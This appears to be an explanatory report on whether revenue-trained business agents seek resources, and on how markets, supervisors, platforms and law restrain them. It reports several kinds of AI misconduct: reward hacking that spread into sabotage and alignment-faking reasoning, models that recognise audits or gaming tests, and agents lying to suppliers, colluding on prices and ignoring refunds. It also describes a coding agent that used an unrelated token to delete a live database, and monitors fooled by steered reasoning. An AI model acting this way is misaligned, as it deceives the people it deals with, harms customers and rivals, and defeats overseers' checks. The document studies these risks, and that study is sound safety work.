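Models can often recognise an audit, which weakens this argument. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 could tell real tasks from artificial copies 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic was also concerned that Opus 4.8 readily identified the company's simulated audits as less realistic than real use. Opus 5 mentioned suspecting a test less often, but Anthropic doesn't know why.

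### How a narrow lesson can spread

Other experiments show that training on one kind of bad behaviour can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praising violent dictators or saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

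When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a security class, training on the same code produced almost no misaligned answers. With the original requests, the model had apparently learned that the assistant is the sort of character that harms its users, and this lesson carried over to other questions.

This experiment trained a model to imitate examples that the researchers had chosen because they were harmful. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, is closer to revenue training because the model discovered for itself that cheating earned rewards. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that a failed test looks like a pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding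 tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks.

The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on unrelated tests worsened at about the same time. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its private reasoning included plans to appear aligned in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A business agent that answers ethics questions well in a chat may therefore still misbehave when it has access to money.

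The researchers largely prevented this by telling the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that setting, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against its trainers' wishes learns to defy them, whereas one that cheats with permission is following instructions.

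If a purchasing agent is told to be honest but earns more profit in training by inventing a rival supplier's quote, training reinforces the lie and possibly also a habit of ignoring instructions whenever money is at stake. That habit should be weaker if the prompt describes the exercise as a negotiation game in which bluffing is allowed. An agent that learns to order more vegetables early in the week breaks no rule, so there is no obvious reason for that lesson to generalize in the same way. On this account, how far the effects of revenue training generalize depends less on the size of the reward than on how often the agent has to break rules to earn it.

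Andon Labs observes that models seem not to want to think of themselves as bad and so find ways to rationalise misconduct that their training rewarded. An agent that lies to suppliers because it believes the shop is fake might learn less general dishonesty than one that believes its victims are real, though this is speculation.

These two studies make it plausible that revenue training could change a model's general character by a different route from instrumental convergence. A model would only have to learn that it is a dishonest character and then behave as such characters do in the text it learned from, without working out that money is useful for its goals. Neither study measured whether models hoard resources. The experiments that trained models to haggle or sell made them less honest, but tested them only on more haggling and selling.

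### Tests for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tries to measure convergent behaviour directly with InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written tasks in six categories, including evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying and deception. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. The paper reports more convergent behaviour in models such as OpenAI's o1, which learned largely from outcomes, than in models trained mainly on human ratings. But the two groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

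Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) avoided this problem in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by following a single model through its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many stages, and gave 16 of these copies the same 76 tasks. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
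|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Most of the rise in instrumental answers came before reinforcement learning began. The number rose from 19 in the first row to 29 when reinforcement learning started, and then to 35 at the peak. The peak may be partly noise, since the copies tested just before and after it scored 34% and 38%. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, slightly more than the 50% expected if both had judged by coin toss.

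The later decline is better established. The copy trained only on imitation gave instrumental answers on 13 tasks where the final model did not, and the reverse was true on 3. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. In a preliminary test of a larger version, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response after 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so if training made the model reason at greater length, the judge may have seen fewer finished answers.

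This is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make models more inclined towards instrumental goals. It is weaker evidence about training on revenue, because these models were rewarded for answers that a computer could check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Once a model has the right answer, more money or more accounts can't improve its score, whereas a model rewarded on revenue can always score higher by earning more. The benchmark also measures what a model writes rather than what it does.

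In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested actions instead. They gave ten models seven realistic office tasks in a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to exceed its budget, and the agent can either cut back the service and ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the shortcut is to run a job under a more privileged account that doesn't belong to the agent. A program checked what the agent had done.

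The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. They took a shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Making the official procedure impossible caused the largest increase, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The models mostly took other people's resources when they couldn't finish the job without them, much as Qwen 3.8 did when it bought a second email service. This behavior is worrying because it disregards rules, but it isn't hoarding. The study didn't compare models with and without revenue training, so it provides a baseline but no evidence about the effect of that training. Alibaba researchers reported that an agent called ROME used computing power to mine cryptocurrency during its training, but that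 account is disputed.

### Why good results can't reveal the aim

A firm can't learn what its agent wants just by looking at which behaviour the training rewarded. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explain that very different patterns of thought can lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

Three agents might each run a shop and always keep $2,000 in reserve for different reasons. The first aims for a high score and has worked out that a reserve prevents missed sales. The second seeks resources for their own sake and runs the shop well because successful agents get more access. The third has no overall aim, only a set of habits that includes not spending when the balance nears $2,000. If all three make the same decisions throughout training, the training updates won't favour any of them, just as they didn't favour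 either of the two sales agents that each closed 100 deals.

A simple formula shows what this implies:

odds after training = odds before training × relative success in training

"Odds before training" means how easily training could produce each kind of agent from the starting model. If all three kinds are equally successful, the last term is 1, and the starting odds determine the result. Those odds depend on the text the model was trained on, its earlier training in honesty, and which solutions are simplest to learn. Sales figures don't measure any of these. Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target amounts to a claim that the starting odds favour habits, while Christiano worries that many different aims would lead an agent to seek influence.

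Small differences in success matter if they persist. If collecting useless contacts reduced the resource-seeker's odds by 1% at every update, its odds after 500 updates would be less than a hundredth of their starting value. To prevent this, it would have to detect that it is in training and avoid collecting such contacts until training ends.

Anthropic found that early versions of Opus 4.8 speculated about a grader during training tasks that never mentioned one. When asked to schedule a social media post for a business, the model listed what the grader would probably check. Anthropic was concerned that these early versions seemed to put appearing to succeed ahead of actually succeeding, though it saw no clear cases of this in the final version. The behavior looks like a general disposition to seek reward, but guessing what a grader will check could also be one more narrow tactic.

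The range of training tasks probably affects the result. Fixed habits, such as the $2,000 reserve, can be enough for an agent that trains in a single shop, but they will often fail across hundreds of businesses with different rules. An agent trained on that range will do better if it works out what is being rewarded, or how to gain more resources in any setting. A firm that wants one agent to run any kind of business may therefore be more likely to get an agent with a general aim.

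### An experiment that could decide

To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on different rewards and then test them on work unrelated to business. All the copies should train in the same simulated company, with the same tools and the same number of updates. The researchers would reward one group for revenue without limit, a second for revenue up to a cap that ordinary trading can reach, and a neutral group for something unrelated to growth, such as keeping accurate stock records.

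The neutral group is necessary because any long agent training might make a model more active and better at finding passwords. If the revenue groups collect more than the neutral group, the revenue reward is the likely cause. Comparing the capped and uncapped groups would show whether the effect depends on an open-ended objective or occurs with any business target.

In the tests, an agent might proofread a report in a folder that also contains unused access keys, or arrange one meeting while having access to the whole company's address book. Researchers would record whether it copied the keys or exported the addresses. The benchmark by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues already has two versions of each task, one in which a permitted shortcut helps and one in which it is useless. An agent that takes the shortcut only when it helps is solving a problem, but one that takes it in both versions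 may be acquiring resources for their own sake.

The three kinds of agent should behave differently:

| What training produced | Unused access keys in an unrelated task | An easy way to alter its own score | A new chance to sign an exclusive supply contract in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bundle of habits | Ignores them | Ignores it | Ignores it, unless it resembles something that worked in training |
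| A reward-seeker | Ignores them, unless they could raise its score | Uses it | Signs if the contract would raise its score |
| A resource-seeker | Takes them if it thinks nobody will notice | Uses it if a high score brings more access | Signs if the contract increases its control |

The experiment would have to be fairly large because the behaviour is likely to be rare. If 2% of the neutral group's test runs involved needless acquisition and the true rate in the revenue group were 6%, researchers would need about 370 test runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each reward would also need several separate training runs, perhaps five or more, because the results from a single trained copy might be a fluke. Training would also have to last much longer than the four updates in the wholesaler experiment.

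Another group could train on unlimited revenue with a prompt that allows bluffing. If needless acquisition fell in this group but not in the others, that would suggest the behavior comes from learning to break rules. If it stayed the same, the usefulness of money would be a better explanation.

The tests would have to look like real work. Opus 4.8 had more trouble recognising Anthropic's audits when the audits continued real coding sessions from inside the company, so researchers could hide the access keys in copies of real projects. Even then, if revenue-trained agents left the keys alone, researchers couldn't easily tell whether the agents had no interest in them or had recognised the test.

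## How well market discipline, contracts and platform rules work in practice

Even a careful experiment might not reveal what goals a revenue-trained agent has, so it matters whether anything outside the agent would stop it from gathering accounts or leverage. There is now evidence on how well rivals, customers, supervisors, platforms and courts restrain agents. Most of it comes from simulations, and nearly all of it concerns agents whose goals were set by a prompt.

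### Rivals and customers

Rivals often broke up cartels in the vending simulations, but that doesn't guarantee competitive prices. When GPT-5.6 Sol broke up a cartel by undercutting its own $2.15 minimum price, it charged only a cent less and still made a profit of 64 cents a bottle.

TechFeed reports final balances in that round of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a total of $17,600. In the four games that Andon Labs ran in September, three newer models that never colluded finished with an average combined balance of $26,554. The newer models may simply be better at running a shop, but they did well without forming a cartel.

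Customers should also be able to punish an agent that treats them badly, and the refund figures seem to suggest they did. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while Sol paid $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). If the $655 covers the same six runs, Sol paid about $109 a run, or 1.5% of its July balance.

These figures show only that refunds cost little. Andon Labs doesn't list service or reputation among the factors that affect sales in the simulation. Simulated customers can email to demand a refund, but those who never get one apparently don't stop buying or warn others. If so, Sol would have won by a slightly larger margin if it had refused refunds.

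Refusing a $3 refund would lose a real shop money if it led to five fewer later sales at a profit of 64 cents each. A vending machine in an office, with the same customers every day, could easily lose that many. Сизов reports that the simulated machines stood on a busy tourist street, where few buyers would ever come back. Even if the simulated customers had behaved realistically, they might not have been able to hurt the agents' sales there without public reviews.

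Suppliers had little protection either. In an earlier test described by the fan site Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. The supplier cut its price by 40%, but the model had also bought from competitors and placed only one more order. The supplier could have withdrawn the discount, but this would not have affected a customer that had already stopped ordering.

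Real customers have disciplined agents mostly by not buying from them. None of the 15 businesses in Andon Labs' trial with real money made more than four sales. This check stops agents that are bad at selling, whether or not they are honest, and it will weaken as agents get better at selling.

### When competition ruins the competitors

Losing money can make an agent's conduct worse. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) gave agents simulated businesses to run, and many of the businesses went bankrupt. Pressure to recover the losses changed which tools the agents chose, and they often turned to harmful options, such as dealings on the dark web. The researchers had made these options available, so the experiment can't show how often a real business agent would seek them out.

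Competition can also undermine itself by driving firms out of business. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had five firms run by language models sell the same product for a simulated year. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 a unit and $2 a day in overheads, and closed permanently if it ran out of cash. Each customer looked at a few firms' prices and bought from the cheapest.

When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt. They undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Prices then rose to about 3.5 times cost because the survivors had few rivals left. All the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived and charged about 1.9 times cost. Each figure comes from only three runs, but the differences are large.

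No firm had to plan this outcome, but an agent with more cash than its rivals could cause it deliberately by selling at a loss until they failed. An agent rewarded on revenue would have a reason to sell at a loss even if it weren't trying to drive out rivals.

Karten and colleagues tried instructing firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their competitors did. When customers compared three firms, the bankruptcy rate for firms run by Gemini fell to 7%, but only if all five firms had the instruction. When customers compared all five, more than 65% of firms failed even if they all had the instruction, whichever model ran them. Price comparison usually protects customers, but here it made collapse more likely because customers cared only about price. The remedy is also legally awkward because, although a firm may decide by itself not to sell at a loss, five rivals that agree on a minimum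 price have formed a cartel.

### Supervisors and instructions

The vending agents could write to their management, but every message got the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 reasoned in one run that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing because there was no clear penalty. The vending results therefore show how agents behave without supervision, and are poor evidence of how they would respond to a manager who could fine them or switch them off.

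A manager who acted on every complaint might create a different problem by giving agents leverage over their rivals. After Sol broke the price agreement, Opus 5 told Sol that it wouldn't report the undercutting because it was competitive, not fraudulent. Sol later asked management to disqualify Opus 5. If management had agreed, Sol would have used the complaints channel to remove a rival.

Instructing agents takes less effort than supervising them, and in one test an instruction eliminated measured collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on pairs of agents in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. It also uses their measure of collusion, the profit gain, which is 0 under full competition and 1 at the monopoly level. Two agents running on GPT-5.4 had an average gain of 0.202, or about $2.30 extra each per period,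 when told to maximise profit. When they were also told to avoid collusion, including the unspoken kind, the gain was zero.

| Agents and conditions | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | 0 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit | $1.55 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0.000 |
| Small DeepSeek model, maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.442 |
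| The same, with a warning that the government monitors its behaviour | $1.62 | 0.278 |
| The same, with fines | $1.64 | 0.393 |
| Small DeepSeek model, maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.188 |

The anti-collusion instruction failed on the small DeepSeek model. The model's profit gain fell only because it raised its price so far that it lost sales. Customers paid more even though the firms earned less, so a regulator who looked only at profits would have mistaken the result for an improvement.

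The warning about monitoring seemed to reduce collusion a little, though the drop could be due to chance. Fines made almost no difference with two firms, and with three the average gain rose from 0.154 to 0.308. A copy of the same model set the fines. It was instructed to fine as little as possible, and its fines took about 4% of the firms' profit. Collusion was earning each of the two firms about $5 a period, and the fines took back little more than $1. In the market that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated, collusion fell steeply when fines were at least 35% of a round's profit. The size of the fines probably explains much of the difference, although the games also differed.

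Instructions may also reduce attempts to gain leverage. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which concerns AI systems that manage other AI systems, an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested. It doesn't give the size of the effect.

All these agents got their goals from prompts. Training on revenue could weaken the effect of such instructions. In El and Zou's experiment, deception mostly rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

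Limits on access don't depend on the agent's cooperation. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had explicit safety rules. When it had a problem with its credentials, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's live database. The deletion also erased the backups, took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

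The agent had gained access outside its task, apparently just to get past an obstacle. A token with narrower permissions, or a second approval before any deletion, would have prevented the damage whatever the agent was trying to do.

### Platforms and sellers that come back

Platforms can limit access for agents they don't own, but the limits usually apply to one account at a time. An agent can open another account, as Qwen 3.8 did when it reached its email limit. Google has extra rules for any domain that sends about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. An agent with 50 domains that each send 900 could send 45,000 a day without triggering those rules, unless Google linked the domains.

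Banning a vendor can affect many agents at once, because firms often rent their agents from the same vendor. LinkedIn banned the sales-agent firm Artisan around the start of 2026, in a dispute involving scraped data, but let it back within weeks.

Platforms also need to know which visitors are agents. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a shopping agent that logged into customers' Amazon accounts without identifying itself. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user should have the same permissions as the user. If that view prevails, platforms will find it harder to set limits that apply only to agents.

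Payment systems offer more precise control. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user signs a digital mandate that states what an agent may buy and on what terms. A mandate for $200 of printer paper would stop an agent from buying up a rival's supplies, but it would not limit what the agent can acquire without paying, such as contacts or a customer's trust.

A second experiment by Karten and colleagues tested a market in which sellers with poor ratings could be replaced by new ones. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest agent ran several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Buyers' votes determined each seller's rating, from 0 to 1. When the rating of one of the agent's sellers fell below 0.3, the agent closed that seller and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8.

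With three fake sellers, fraud accounted for less than 5% of revenue. When nine of the twelve sellers were fake, it accounted for 10% to 17%, so buyers must have avoided most of the fraudulent offers. But they did so partly by not buying at all, and the number of bids fell from about ten a round to six.

Karten and colleagues also instructed buyers to check each price against the claimed quality and the seller's rating. With six fake sellers, this cut the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30%. A starting rating of 0.8 is generous. A platform could start new sellers lower or ask them for a deposit, though either measure would also burden honest newcomers.

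### What the law covers

US law is much stricter about automated calls than about email. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 lets a firm email strangers without their consent if the message is honest about its sender and offers a way to opt out. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers generally need consent first. Recipients can claim $500 a call, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a firm $5 million. An agent that accounts for penalties would therefore send emails instead.

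Competition law applies most clearly when firms make a deal, as the vending agents did by email. It mostly doesn't cover firms that keep prices high just by watching each other, like two petrol stations on the same road. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain without talking, but that AI agents don't have this difficulty. California's recent Assembly Bill 325 helps plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy.

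An agent that knows the law may still not follow it. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements, including proposals to divide up products or set minimum prices.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, wants responsibility to stay with the people and firms behind an agent. Brinsa reports that he objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at a Reuters event in September 2026. He said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. The PocketOS case is a partial counterexample. The agent there broke its written rules, but it used only access that the company had left open to it.

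Ferguson's remarks have no legal force, but they indicate how the agency may treat the next case. He has also opposed holding a toolmaker liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive. In his view, the maker should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law. Under that standard, a firm that tells its sales agent to maximise revenue would usually face more legal risk than the company that built the model.

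### Testing agents before they set prices

The position paper on collusion proposes that agents pass a test of their behaviour before they make market decisions, because an agent can collude without any incriminating message. Part of its evidence is an experiment on the small DeepSeek model. The researchers picked 50 moments that had moved the game towards collusion and 50 that had moved it towards competition, and calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two sets. By adding or subtracting that difference while the model reasoned, they could move its profit gain from 0.013 to 0.781. A model that read the written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout.

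The experiment shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while its reasoning looks just as innocent. It doesn't show that unaltered agents hide their collusion, and larger models may explain their behaviour more faithfully. Even so, the result is a reason to put less trust in any check that relies on reading an agent's reasoning, including checks on why the agent keeps spare accounts.

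Under the proposal, examiners would keep the tests off the public internet and change them often. They would judge agents on the prices they set and the profits they earn against both collusive and competitive rivals. To pass, an agent would have to price close to the competitive level, so the DeepSeek model that lost sales by charging too much would fail. A certificate would cover one fixed prompt, and new instructions or further training would void it. This strict condition is needed because a revenue target in the prompt was enough to make some of the coffee roasters arrange sham trades.

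An agent might also recognise the test and behave well only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut their emissions only then. The paper suggests checking the model's internal activity for signs of this, since its written reasoning might not reveal it.

Critics argue that simple pricing games overstate the danger in real markets, which have many firms and changing conditions. The results of Keppo and colleagues partly support this, because prices came close to the competitive level with five sellers. Another objection is that software shouldn't face stricter rules than managers, who may lawfully watch a competitor's prices and respond. The paper answers that the law tolerated the resulting high prices only because they were hard to prevent or prove.

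Karten and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, using a score that gave equal weight to market stability, resistance to fraud, the survival of the market and the agent's own profit. It then scored higher than all the larger models they tested, partly because those models had no such training. The result still shows that an outcome reward can include harm to others. Owners may be reluctant to use a reward in which their own profit counts for only a quarter, unless a regulator or platform requires it.

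### Acquisition that breaks no rule

Market discipline, contracts and platform rules work best when an agent's acquisition of resources or influence harms someone who has evidence of it, such as emails agreeing on a price or a record of a payment the agent wasn't authorized to make. They are much less effective when everyone involved has agreed to the deal.

Suppose an agent keeps the accounts of 200 bakeries for $100 a month each, in a format that only its own firm's software can read. Moving to a rival would cost a bakery $3,000. A bakery that looks two years ahead will accept an increase of up to $125 a month rather than switch, so the agent can raise its price to $220 and collect an extra $24,000 a month in total. It can do this without lying, making a deal with a competitor or exceeding its budget.

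Competition would have worked better before the bakeries signed up, because a rival now has to cover a bakery's $3,000 moving cost to win it over. The firm is also probably too small for competition law to treat it as a monopoly. A contract that guaranteed each bakery a usable copy of its records would prevent most of this lock-in, but the bakeries would have to ask for it before they depended on the agent.

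Influence spread over many small accounts is hard to detect because each platform sees only part of it. An agent might run 50 email domains, a dozen online shops and a few hundred forum accounts, each within the limits for a single account. Linking every account to a verified principal would reveal the total, but the total alone wouldn't show wrongdoing, because a firm can lawfully own many shops and domains. The agent's owner can most easily see everything it controls, but has little reason to object while revenue is rising.
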